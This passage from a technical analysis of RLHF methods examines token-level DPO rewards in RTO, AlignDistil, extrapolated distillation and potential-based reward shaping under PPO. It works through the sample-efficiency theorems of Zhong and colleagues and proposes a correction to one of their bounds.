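A two-token reply illustrates the difference. Suppose the reference and DPO models both give the first tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each. After A, the two models give the same probabilities for the second token. After B, the reference model gives two continuations 0.5 each, and the DPO model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. At $w=5$ the combined teacher still chooses A and B with equal probability, because the models' first-token probabilities are the same. The optimal policy for whole replies chooses B about 90% of the time, because only B leads to a continuation with a high log ratio.

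PPO can optimise for those later rewards because its advantages include them. For $w$ above 1, $\log Z_w$ is never negative, so the best policy somewhat favours longer replies with more positions where the models disagree. This may be one reason RTO needs the sequence-level score to keep reply lengths reasonable, though no experiment has isolated this effect.

### AlignDistil's teacher and its results

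Zhang and colleagues made two changes to the basic combined teacher. DPO rewards ranked held-out replies a little less accurately than an ordinary reward model, so they trained a second DPO model on the same pairs with the labels swapped. This *reverse DPO model* learns to prefer the worse reply. Their contrastive reward is the log ratio of the normal DPO model to the reverse one, and the normal DPO model also replaces the SFT model as the anchor of the KL penalty. The teacher's logits become

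$$z_h = z_h^{\text{dpo}} + \alpha_h\big(z_h^{\text{dpo}} - z_h^{\text{rev}}\big).$$

Any positive $\alpha_h$ takes the teacher beyond the DPO model. The other change varies this weight from token to token, increasing it with the total variation distance between the two DPO models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their next-token probabilities. The teacher therefore stays close to the DPO model where the two models nearly agree and extrapolates further where they differ sharply.

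The experiments trained two small chat models, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The table gives results on two benchmarks that compare a model's replies with GPT-4's, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and its length-controlled win rate is the percentage of comparisons won after a statistical correction for reply length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical questions. The on-policy version of AlignDistil trains on the student's own replies, and the off-policy version uses the preferred replies in the dataset.

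| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2 | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5 | Arena-Hard, Qwen2 | Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.10 | 12.57 | 1.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 6.42 | 14.35 | 3.0 | 17.1 |
| DPO, coefficient 0.01 | 10.72 | 14.09 | 7.0 | 16.2 |
| PPO | 4.86 | 18.06 | 2.7 | 15.9 |
| RTO | 8.92 | 16.54 | 6.7 | 18.2 |
| AlignDistil, off-policy | 11.79 | 21.16 | 10.5 | 24.1 |
| AlignDistil, on-policy | 12.93 | 19.45 | 11.0 | 24.0 |

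RTO scored higher than DPO in all four columns, which is direct evidence against the objection for chat models. AlignDistil beat both in every column. The DPO run with a coefficient of 0.01 tests a way to extrapolate with less compute, since lowering the DPO coefficient should have a similar effect to raising $w$. This run beat RTO on Qwen2 without any reinforcement learning, but did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on Qwen2.5. The models were small, the judge was automatic, and Zhang and colleagues ran RTO as a baseline for their own method, so the gaps between methods could change with other models or more careful tuning.

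The contrastive reward accounts for part of AlignDistil's gain. On Qwen2.5, replacing it with the ordinary DPO reward lowered the on-policy version's length-controlled win rate from 19.45 to 16.51, almost the same as RTO's 16.54.

The case for a varying weight is less clear. With a constant weight of 1.0, off-policy training reached a win rate of 18.40 and an average reply length of 2,332. The adaptive weight raised the win rate to 21.16 and the average length only to 2,424. A constant weight of 2.0 gave a higher win rate, 25.17, but replies averaged 4,434. The KL divergence from the DPO model was also higher, at about 35 compared with 23 for the adaptive weight. Zhang and colleagues consider the model trained with a constant weight of 2.0 over-optimized. The adaptive weight mainly produced a better trade-off between win rate and length.

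Learning from the whole vocabulary also sped up training. In a test on 10,000 prompts, AlignDistil raised the training reward more than twice as fast as a simple policy-gradient method that rewarded only the sampled tokens. This comparison did not use an outside judgment of the replies.

### How far beyond the teacher

Several groups applied the same formula to reasoning models in 2026. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed generalized on-policy distillation (G-OPD), which puts an adjustable weight on the log-ratio reward. This weight corresponds to $w$, and they call the method ExOPD when the weight is above 1. At each position, their training code counts only the reward for the next token, so the target is the combined teacher $q_w$ rather than the policy that is optimal for whole replies.

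They trained two teachers from Qwen3-4B-Non-Thinking with reinforcement learning, one on 57,000 mathematics problems and the other on 25,000 coding problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. They then distilled each teacher back into the original model at six weights from 0.25 to 1.5. The original model served as the reference, as the SFT model does in RTO.

Below 1, the student's accuracy and reply length were between those of the starting model and the teacher. At 1, the student roughly matched the teacher. At 1.25, the student averaged 48.0% accuracy on four mathematics contests, compared with 46.0% for the teacher and 15.4% for the starting model. It scored 62.1% on three coding benchmarks, compared with 61.2% for the teacher. At 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was exploiting tokens with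 excessively large log ratios, as in the rare-token example.

A student might beat its teacher only because the teacher was undertrained, so Yang and colleagues gave the mathematics teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its average to 46.9%. The student had reached 48.0% after 50 steps of distillation, so extrapolation was at least a faster way to improve.

A single student distilled from both teachers averaged 47.7% on mathematics and 62.0% on coding, slightly above each specialist teacher in its own field. When a 30-billion-parameter teacher was distilled into the 4-billion-parameter model, ExOPD scored 45.3%, compared with 42.6% for ordinary distillation, but this was still below the teacher's 59.7%.

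A later comparison did not reproduce the success at equal size. In *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, each with a teacher trained from the same starting model with reinforcement learning. Extrapolation with log ratios fell short of the teacher on all four pairs. Their own method, which extrapolates the models' internal activations instead of their output probabilities, roughly matched or exceeded the teachers.

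Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to sampling noise. Even when the student is close to the teacher, the reward for a sampled token has a variance proportional to $(w-1)^2$, which is 0.0625 at a weight of 1.25 and 16 at a weight of 5. But the useful part of the update also grows with $w-1$, so the larger variance alone does not worsen the signal-to-noise ratio. RTO also normalizes its advantages, which removes their overall scale.

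RTO's nominal weight of 5 is not directly comparable to the 1.5 that caused trouble for ExOPD, because the same weight moves the policy further when the scoring model is further from the reference. A DPO model after one epoch on preference pairs and a reasoning model after long reinforcement learning may have log ratios of very different sizes. PPO may also stop well before its optimum, whereas ordinary distillation in Yang and colleagues' experiments brought the student to the teacher's level.

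### Students of cautious teachers

Extrapolation should help most when the scoring model has moved in the right direction but not far enough. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) tested something close to this on mathematics in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 1,000 problems and trained a teacher on this fixed set for many more steps than usual. Their most effective teachers used a reward in the DPO form, but learned it from solutions labeled right or wrong instead of preference pairs. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model using the teacher's token log ratios in PPO's clipped objective.

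They compared two signals for this last stage. The first is the log ratio of the teacher to the current student, which corresponds to $w=1$ and shrinks as the student approaches the teacher. The second is the log ratio of the teacher to the starting model. This ratio stays fixed, so there is no KL penalty ($\beta_2 = 0$ in RTO's notation), and only clipping and a short run limit how much the student changes.

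The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, scored 56.0% on a mathematics contest, and the teacher scored 61.0%. With the shrinking signal, the student stopped improving at about 61%. With the fixed signal, it scored 65.1% after 10 steps and 63.8% after 16. This comparison is the clearest test of the objection because only the reference in the log ratio changed. Chen and colleagues used the same contest to choose their settings, so the 65.1% is probably somewhat too high.

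The student's lead disappeared when Chen and colleagues lowered the teacher's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001, which weakened the pull toward the starting model. The new teacher scored 67.6% and its student 67.1%. The researchers concluded that the original teacher had probably been too conservative. This suggests that a fair baseline for RTO is the best DPO model found across several coefficients, not just the one that supplies the rewards.

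The gains over the teacher were small across five mathematics benchmarks. Distillation with the DPO-style reward raised the average from 72.9% to 73.3% for the Qwen model and from 76.7% to 77.7% for Nanbeige4-3B. With a teacher trained by GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning, distillation lowered the Nanbeige average from 73.6% to 73.5%.

Distillation also kept the model closer to its starting point. Three rounds, each with fresh data and a cautious 10-step distillation, raised the average across three contests from 67.9% to 76.4%. Training a teacher directly for a second round raised that average only from 73.8% to 74.0%.

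A log ratio can be useful even when the scoring model is bad. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues pushed a Qwen teacher so far that its five-benchmark average fell to 36.4%, about half the starting model's 68.5%. They rewarded the student with the log ratio between this damaged model and one of its earlier checkpoints, and the student reached 71.1%. The log ratio still favoured better solutions, although neither model would have been a good one to imitate.

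### Limiting the distance

With a fixed weight, the target moves much further at some positions than at others, because the log ratios there are much larger. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) sets the direction and the distance separately. At each position, it caps the target's KL divergence from the teacher at $\epsilon$. The direction combines two log ratios, which compare the teacher with its earlier checkpoint and with the initial student. The log ratio for whichever of those two models is closer to the teacher gets more weight.

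They also prove a bound for unlikely tokens. If the teacher gives a set of tokens a probability $p$, the target can give it at most

$$\frac{\epsilon+\log 2}{\log(1/p)}.$$

For the rare token above, with $p = 0.01$ under the DPO model, a limit of $\epsilon = 1$ would cap the target at 37%, when it would otherwise be 99%. That is still a large increase, so the limit prevents only the most extreme cases.

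Fang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 students on mathematics problems, using larger released Qwen3 models as teachers. The table shows average accuracy on three contests.

| Model or method | 8B teacher, 4B student | 4B teacher, 1.7B student | 30B teacher, 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 19.58 | 4.84 | 27.35 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 27.57 | 14.22 | 38.91 |
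| ExOPD | 32.08 | 20.02 | 33.78 |
| D²-OPD | 47.19 | 22.31 | 46.27 |
| Teacher | 77.80 | 34.67 | 78.44 |

D²-OPD was the best training method in every setting, but no student came close to its teacher. With the 30B teacher, ExOPD did worse than ordinary distillation. No earlier checkpoint was available in that setting, so the initial student served as the reference. In the 8B-to-4B setting, D²-OPD scored 47.19, compared with 34.22 without extrapolation and 43.30 without the hard limit on distance. Fang and colleagues report one training run per configuration, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The results support using extrapolation to teach a smaller student, but they provide little evidence about whether a student can beat the scoring model.

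None of these 2026 experiments used a DPO chat model as the teacher. ExOPD's same-size teachers were trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, Chen and colleagues trained theirs on the outcomes of mathematics problems, and D²-OPD used released Qwen3 models and tested only on mathematics. Correct answers give a more reliable direction for extrapolation than noisy human comparisons, so extrapolation may be riskier for chat. The AlignDistil comparison is closer to RTO's setting, but it covers only two 1.5-billion-parameter models.

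## Why spreading the reward over tokens changes what PPO learns

Moving reward from one token to another doesn't change the best policy, but it can change how much PPO learns in a run as short as RTO's single epoch. Position matters because PPO credits a token mainly with what happens in the next few dozen tokens.

### How a late reward reaches an early token

With the discount at 1, GAE multiplies a prediction error $l$ tokens later by $\lambda^l$. RTO and the standard PPO baseline both used $\lambda = 0.95$ on UltraFeedback, so the weight is 0.60 after 10 tokens, 0.08 after 50 and about 0.006 after 100. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) treats that last value as effectively zero. Replies in the UltraFeedback runs could be up to 1,024 tokens long.

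Regrouping the terms of GAE shows where an early token's credit comes from:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l r_{t+l} \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{l\ge 1}\lambda^{l-1}V(s_{t+l}) \;-\; V(s_t).$$

Only the first sum contains actual rewards, and the other terms are the critic's predictions. In standard PPO the learned score comes at the end, so a token 100 places earlier receives about 0.6% of it directly. The rest of that token's credit depends on how the critic's predictions change, mostly over the next 20 tokens or so.

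Suppose a 200-token summary contains a false salary at token 40 that lowers the final score by 1. If the critic's predictions stay the same after the mistake, that token's advantage falls by $0.95^{160}$, or about 0.0003. If the DPO model gives the false figure a tenth of the probability that the reference model gives it, and $\beta_1 = 0.05$, the log-ratio reward immediately lowers the token's advantage by 0.115, about 400 times as much.

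The critic's training has the same problem. Its target at each state is usually the advantage estimate plus its current prediction, so the final score has almost no weight in the targets for early states. Over many updates, predictions for later states improve, and those for earlier states follow, but any errors spread backwards in the same way.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied this on long mathematical solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. After ordinary PPO, the model wrote much shorter solutions and scored 5.6% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Two changes to the critic raised the score to 41.9%.

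One change was to train the critic for 100 steps before updating the policy. PPO pipelines often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score finished replies and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. The critic's predictions therefore rise as a reply gets longer, which gives early tokens too much credit and pushes the policy toward short replies. RTO's critic also started as a copy of a reward model, so it could have the same bias.

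The other change was to use $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy, so that the final reward reaches every state in full when training the critic. With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the policy scored 41.3% at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 41.9% at 0.99, but only 29.4% at 1. Sending the full outcome back to every token removes the bias caused by the critic's errors but makes the policy updates noisier.

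It is harder to tell how much the decay itself hurt performance. Yuan and colleagues also report 29.4% for a run without separate values of $\lambda$. Its scores are identical on three of four measures to those of the run with $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. If these are the same run, the 29.4% reflects the effect of noisy policy updates, not of decay in the critic's targets.

*VAPO* provides somewhat better evidence. Its complete method scored 60 on AIME 2024. Without separate values of $\lambda$ the score was 33, a loss that the researchers attribute to the decay. They also made the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the reply length $n$:

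$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,n}.$$

Replacing the adaptive $\lambda$ in *VAPO* with a fixed value lowered the score to 45. The adaptive rule gives 0.995 for a 4,000-token solution and 0.95 for a 400-token reply, so RTO's setting was not unusually low for chat. In both cases, the weight on the final reward at the first token is between one and two billionths. Early tokens therefore still depend on the critic, and *VAPO* relies on training the critic with $\lambda = 1$ to give it good targets.

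Both experiments rewarded only the answers to mathematics problems, whose solutions can run to thousands of tokens. Chat replies are shorter, so the critic has to propagate the reward over fewer tokens. But the reward's direct weight is already negligible after 100 tokens, and many chat replies are longer than that.

### Extra rewards that preserve the best policy

Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. The risk is that the policy learns to collect the extra rewards instead of doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to extra rewards without a particular structure. To get that structure, choose a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state, and pay its change at every step:

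$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The theorem states that adding $F$ to the reward preserves the optimal policy. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Without further assumptions about the decision process, any other transformation can lead to a worse policy, except rescaling the reward by a positive constant or shifting it.

With $\gamma = 1$, the changes in potential over a reply sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. The starting potential depends only on the prompt. If every finished reply has a potential of zero, shaping adds the same amount to the total reward of every reply to that prompt, so it cannot change which replies are best.

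For a language model, the natural potential is the DPO log ratio accumulated so far:

$$\Phi(s_h) = \beta_1\sum_{i<h}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)}.$$

The potential starts at zero, and each new token changes it by that token's log-ratio reward. It must return to zero at the end of the reply, so the reply's total log-ratio reward must be subtracted from the last token's reward. The shaping rewards then add up to zero on every reply, and the objective is the same as in standard PPO, including the KL penalty.

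RTO omits the subtraction, so its best policy differs from that of standard PPO. Zhong and colleagues tested the version with the subtraction under the name RS-PPO. They also tested a version that gives RTO's entire reward at the end, labeled DDPO in their results table and DPPO elsewhere in the paper. The following table shows each scheme applied to the four-token reply from the earlier reward formula example, with its invented score of 0.80 and without the KL terms.

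| Scheme | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 (end) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| RTO | 0.035 | −0.055 | 0.009 | 0.820 | 0.809 |
| DDPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| RS-PPO | 0.035 | −0.055 | 0.009 | 0.811 | 0.800 |

Almost any way of dividing a fixed score among tokens fits the theorem. A language model's state contains all the text so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to it, and the total reward given so far can serve as the potential. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer DPO log ratios over random numbers that add up to zero. Random numbers would leave the optimum unchanged but make the updates noisier.

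### Why DPO log ratios might be a good choice

The case for DPO comes from the identity that Equation 4.3 in the RTO paper sums over a whole reply. Its derivation starts from the form of the optimal policy at a single token,

$$\pi^*(y_h\mid s_h) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s_h,y_h)-V^*(s_h)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Q^*(s_h,y_h)$ measures the best expected outcome after choosing $y_h$. In the notation of Zhong and colleagues, it includes the reference model's part of the KL penalty. Since the chosen token determines the next state,

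$$Q^*(s_h,y_h) = r(s_h,y_h)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)+V^*(s_{h+1}).$$

Taking the logarithm of the policy and substituting for $Q^*$ gives the formula already used to interpret a token's log ratio:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)} = r(s_h,y_h)+V^*(s_{h+1})-V^*(s_h).$$

Each token's log ratio is therefore its true reward plus a shaping term whose potential is $V^*$.

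As a two-token example, let $\beta = 1$, and let the reference model choose A or B as the first token with equal probability. The second token is always an end token. A reply that starts with A gets a reward of 1 at the end, and one that starts with B gets 0. The optimal policy chooses A with probability 0.73, so A has a log ratio of $\ln(0.73/0.5)$, or 0.38, and B has one of −0.62. The end token has a log ratio of 0 because both policies always choose it. The log ratios therefore move the credit from the end of the reply to the first token, which determined the reward.

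If the DPO model were the true optimum $\pi^*$, PPO wouldn't need to account for future rewards. With equal coefficients on the log-ratio reward and the KL penalty, the two terms combine as in on-policy distillation, so maximizing the expected combined reward for each token separately would make the policy match $\pi^*$ in every state. Once it does, the expected future reward is zero everywhere, so a critic that always predicted zero would be correct. PPO could therefore use $\lambda = 0$ and still find the optimum.

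RTO doesn't meet these conditions. Its DPO model is trained on a finite set of noisy comparisons, $\beta_1$ was five times $\beta_2$ on UltraFeedback, and the sequence-level score is still added at the end of the response. PPO therefore still has to propagate some credit back to earlier tokens.

The identity also explains why the accumulated log ratio is a sensible potential for RS-PPO. If people's preferences depend on a reward that arrives only at the end, the optimal log ratios up to state $s_h$ add up to $V^*(s_h)-V^*(s_1)$, which is how much the reply's prospects have improved or worsened since the prompt. The critic has to predict something similar, but for the current policy instead of the optimal one.

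Preference pairs alone cannot determine this division of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) call two token rewards equivalent if they differ only by potential-based shaping. They prove that equivalent rewards give the same preferences between replies and the same optimal policy, and that a log ratio can represent each group of equivalent rewards. Many token rewards therefore fit the pairs equally well, and DPO selects the one that would be easiest for a short-sighted learner. How closely a real DPO model approximates that reward depends on the training data.

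### Why an exact critic would make shaping redundant

PPO already has a critic to forecast the outcome, and this limits how much shaping can add. Suppose the critic's predictions $V$ are exact for the current policy. After shaping, the correct prediction in each state is $V(s)-\Phi(s)$, because the policy has already received $\Phi(s)$ in extra reward. With this updated critic, the prediction error is

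$$\tilde\delta = r+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\big[V(s')-\Phi(s')\big]-\big[V(s)-\Phi(s)\big] = r+V(s')-V(s) = \delta.$$

Every prediction error is the same as before, so GAE gives the same advantages for any $\lambda$, and PPO makes the same update.

In their 2015 paper on GAE, Schulman and colleagues show that potential-based shaping leaves the true advantages unchanged for every policy, not only the optimal one. They also interpret GAE as shaping that uses the critic as the potential and then gives later shaped rewards less weight through $\lambda$. The DPO log ratios thus give PPO another potential, which is already trained when reinforcement learning begins.

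In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves a related result for algorithms that learn Q-values, which estimate the total reward after each possible action. Adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the initial Q-values, so this kind of shaping amounts to a better starting guess. The proof doesn't cover PPO with a neural critic, but it suggests that the log ratios should help most early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate.

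At $\lambda = 1$, an inaccurate critic adds noise but no bias, so shaping can only change how noisy the updates are. At $\lambda = 0.95$, shaping can also correct some of the bias in the credit for early tokens. RTO had a critic of about 1 billion parameters and trained for one epoch, so shaping could have helped it a lot.

### Moving the same reward to different tokens

Zhong and colleagues tested how much the position of rewards matters by moving RTO's rewards. Their Semi-RTO variant adds up the token rewards in each sentence and assigns the sum to the punctuation mark that ends it. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and style-controlled win rates on Arena-Hard. Both adjust for the judge's bias toward wordy replies.

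| Variant | Where the log-ratio reward goes | In the reply's total reward? | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | Every token | Yes | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| Semi-RTO | End of each sentence | Yes | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| DDPO | End of the reply | Yes | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RS-PPO | Every token, subtracted at the end | No | 27.52 | 19.2 |

RTO, Semi-RTO and DDPO have the same total reward and so, in theory, the same best policy. Giving the whole reward at the end lowered the score by about 6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7 on Arena-Hard. These drops are too large to be explained by the choice of benchmark prompts, since the sampling error of a single score on benchmarks of this size is somewhat under 2 points. The 1.3-point gap between RTO and Semi-RTO on Arena-Hard, however, could easily be chance. Zhong and colleagues give one score per variant, so their results don't show how much scores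 would vary between training runs.

According to the paper, DDPO delays "all rewards" to the end token, but it is unclear whether that includes the KL penalty. If it does, DDPO had an even sparser signal than standard PPO, which applies the penalty at every token, and this could explain part of the drop in DDPO's scores.

The summarization experiment repeated the comparison, and its listed settings include no sequence-level score. After one epoch, or roughly 240 PPO iterations, the average DPO reward was about 0.4 for RTO and −0.2 for the variant with all rewards at the end. GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to that variant's in 67% of 100 comparisons. The end-reward variant beat the SFT model in only 51% of comparisons, so giving the whole reward at the end produced almost no measurable improvement in the summaries.

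The SFT model's expected log ratio on its own text is minus a KL divergence, so it is below zero before training starts, and the negative average doesn't mean that PPO made the model worse. The two curves are still comparable because both runs were trained on the reward that the curves show. PPO increased that reward much faster when it was given token by token.

### Is shaping the reason for RTO's gains?

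RTO could beat standard PPO because the DPO model adds useful information to the total reward, or because the token rewards make learning easier. Zhong and colleagues attribute the improvement to easier learning, based on two variants of the method and on how the sequence-level score changed during training. DDPO keeps the DPO reward in the total but loses most of the benefit. RS-PPO removes the DPO reward from the total and scores about as well as RTO. It was half a point ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and about a point behind on Arena-Hard, and both gaps could be due to chance.

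But the subtraction in RS-PPO is itself a reward at the last token, and GAE weakens it like any other late reward. With the same critic, the advantages under RTO and RS-PPO differ at token $t$ by only

$$\lambda^{H-t}\,\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Less than 1% of the subtraction reaches tokens more than 90 positions before the end. In a 400-token reply, most tokens therefore get nearly the same credit under both schemes until the critic learns to predict the subtraction. RS-PPO could score as well as RTO simply because PPO was still optimizing the DPO reward at most positions. The result shows that the local rewards matter more than the exact total, but not that RS-PPO was moving toward standard PPO's optimum during its one epoch.

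The comparison also lacks a matching baseline. RS-PPO has the same total reward as PPO with the 1B reward model, so the direct test of shaping would be a PPO run with the same reward model and 1B critic, but with the whole score given at the last token. Zhong and colleagues report no benchmark result for such a run. Their standard PPO baseline, which scored 19.47 on AlpacaEval 2 and 16.2 on Arena-Hard, used an 8B reward model, an 8B critic and a higher policy learning rate.

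It's unclear which way this mismatch biases the result. Larger reward models are often more accurate, so the published comparison could understate the benefit of shaping. But the two reward models also started from different language models, and the paper doesn't compare their accuracy.

The size of the critic may matter more. Shaping adds nothing when the critic is exact, so its benefit should shrink as the critic improves. The losses from delaying the reward come from runs with a small critic, and an 8B critic might have benefited less from shaping. Standard PPO's lead over DDPO on Arena-Hard, 16.2 to 13.1, fits this explanation, but the different reward model or learning rate could also explain it. Running RS-PPO with the 8B critic would test this, as would giving standard PPO a critic trained with $\lambda = 1$. If either change removed most of the gap between RS-PPO and PPO, a better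 critic could replace the DPO model.

### Dividing the score by attention

Token rewards can come from an ordinary sequence-level reward model as well as from a DPO model. Zhong and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Chan and colleagues that uses the ordinary model. A transformer reward model computes attention values, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation at a later position. The method uses these values to divide the final score among the reply's tokens.

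Splitting the original score across tokens is also potential-based shaping if the shares add up to that score. The potential is the total reward given so far. This method leaves the best policy unchanged without subtracting anything at the end, and it needs no DPO model.

However, the two methods can give the same token quite different rewards. Ordinary attention weights are never negative, so dividing a positive score in proportion to them cannot penalize any token. In the four-token example, a 30% share would give the second token 0.24, whereas its log-ratio reward is −0.055 because DPO training made that token less likely. Attention reflects how much the reward model used a token, so a serious mistake may receive a large share of a positive score. PPO could still give the mistake a low advantage, but only if the critic had expected more reward from that point. Zhong and colleagues did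 not compare against the attention method, so their results do not show whether log ratios work better.

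## What the sample-efficiency theorems prove

Zhong and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect RTO to need less data. Proposition 3.2 compares a learner that receives a reward for each token with one that receives only the total reward for a reply. Theorem 4.2 bounds how far a policy trained on preference pairs can fall short of the best one. Both results concern idealized learners that differ from RTO in important ways.

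### Searching for the best reply

Proposition 3.2 describes a search problem with one prompt, a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and replies of exactly $H$ tokens. An ideal language model $\pi^*$ determines the rewards. A token's reward is the log of the probability that this model gives it, and a reply's reward is the sum:

$$r_t(s_h,y_h)=\log\pi^*(y_h\mid s_h),\qquad r_s(x,y)=\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_t(s_h,y_h)=\log\pi^*(y\mid x).$$

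The learner submits complete replies one at a time. After each reply, it receives either the total reward or the reward for each token. It tries to find the reply with the highest total, and the sample complexity is the number of replies it has to submit to do so.

If the learner receives only a total score for each reply, it can infer almost nothing about other replies from one low score. In the worst case, it has to try all $A^H$ replies.

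With token rewards, the number of replies that suffices depends on how much probability the ideal model gives its most likely reply. Let $\xi$ be a number such that this probability is at least $A^{-\xi}$. The probability is always at least $A^{-H}$, so $\xi$ never needs to exceed $H$, and Zhong and colleagues expect it to be much smaller in practice. By the proposition, $A^{\min(\xi+1,H)}$ replies are enough.

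The proof treats the possible replies as a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch adds a token, and each complete reply is a leaf. The probability of a partial reply can only fall as tokens are added. Once it drops below $A^{-\xi}$, none of the continuations can be the best reply, so the learner can discard them. The learner can tell from token rewards where the probability crossed this threshold, but can tell from their total only that it crossed somewhere in the reply.

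Zhong and colleagues illustrate the proof with two tokens, replies of length three and $\xi=1$, which puts the threshold at 1/2. The table names the tokens a and b and uses probabilities that fit their example.

| Reply submitted | Running probability, up to the crossing | Replies ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| baa | 1/8 | All four that start with b |
| aba | 7/8, 1/8 | Both that start with ab |
| aab | 7/8, 3/4, 1/4 | Only this one |
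| aaa | 7/8, 3/4, 1/2 | None, because this is the best reply |

Every reply the learner submits either crosses the threshold at a new place or is the best reply. There are only three places to cross, so the search takes at most four replies, compared with up to eight for a learner that sees only totals.

### A missing factor of $H$

The proof needs an upper bound on the number of these crossings. Zhong and colleagues count at most $A^{\xi+1}$, including the leaves that never cross, but that count appears to be too low. The following check is this report's own.

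Suppose one reply has probability 1, so that $\xi=0$ and the proposition's limit is $A$ submissions. At each of the reply's $H$ positions, each of the other $A-1$ tokens leads to a separate crossing, which makes $H(A-1)+1$ nodes. With $A=2$ and $H=3$, there are four nodes, but the limit is two submissions. No search strategy can guarantee success within that limit, because after a wrong token the later rewards apply to continuations of the wrong text. An unlucky learner therefore learns about only one position per submission and needs at least three submissions.

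The probabilities of all partial replies of a given length add up to 1, so at most $A^{\xi}$ of those replies can be at or above the threshold. Each has $A$ possible next tokens, and there are $H$ lengths. The corrected limit is therefore $H A^{\xi+1}$, or $A^H$ if that is smaller. When $\xi$ is well below $H$, the extra factor barely affects the comparison with $A^H$.

Suppose a realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a best reply of 400 tokens, to which the ideal model gives an average probability of 0.8 per token. The whole reply has a probability of about $10^{-39}$, so $\xi$ is about 7.8, far below 400, as Zhong and colleagues expect. The learner that sees only totals may need $10^{2000}$ replies. The corrected limit for token rewards is about $10^{46}$, which is vastly smaller but still far too many to collect. PPO needs far fewer replies because it starts from a policy that already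 writes sensible text and its neural network generalizes from one reply to another.

Generalization would help the other learner too. If each token's reward depended only on the token and its position, the learner could work out every token reward from the totals of $H(A-1)+1$ well-chosen replies, which is four instead of eight in the small tree. Real text lacks this simple structure, but a reward model does learn from similarities between replies, and the figure of $A^H$ applies only when there are none to exploit.

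### Who supplies the token rewards

The token rewards in Proposition 3.2 are the ideal policy's log probabilities. Nobody has these in RLHF, where preference pairs reveal only differences between sums of token rewards. The proposition therefore compares a learner that has extra information with one that lacks it, rather than two ways of using the same preference pairs. It also doesn't bound the number of pairs that people have to label.

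The result fits the PPO stage of RTO better, because by then the frozen DPO model can score any token without further labeling. If the DPO model replaces $\pi^*$, the proposition concerns how quickly a learner can find the replies that this model rates most highly, and token scores do help with that search. Whether people would also rate those replies highly depends on the DPO model's accuracy, which the proposition assumes.

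### A guarantee for preference pairs

Theorem 4.2 does start from preference pairs. It assumes that each token's true reward is linear,

$$r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta^*,$$

where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features of the token and its context, and $\theta^*$ is an unknown list of weights. The feature vector has length at most $L$ and the weight vector at most $B$. Algorithm 1, the idealized version of RTO, has three steps:

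1. Estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, so that the summed token rewards predict people's choices as well as possible.
2. Reduce each token's estimated reward according to how uncertain it is.
3. Compute the exact best policy for the reduced rewards, including the KL penalty.

The second step is called pessimism. It replaces the estimate with

$$\hat r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_{\text{MLE}}-\varrho\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}},\qquad \|\phi\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}}=\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}\phi}.$$

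The matrix $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ records how the two replies in each pair differ in their summed features, plus a small constant $\lambda$ on the diagonal. The norm is small for features that often differed between paired replies. With one feature, $\lambda=1$, and pairs that each differ by one unit, a token with a feature value of 1 has an uncertainty of about 0.1 after 100 pairs and 0.01 after 10,000. Lowering the reward for uncertain tokens discourages the policy from pursuing tokens that look good only because the data contains little evidence about them.

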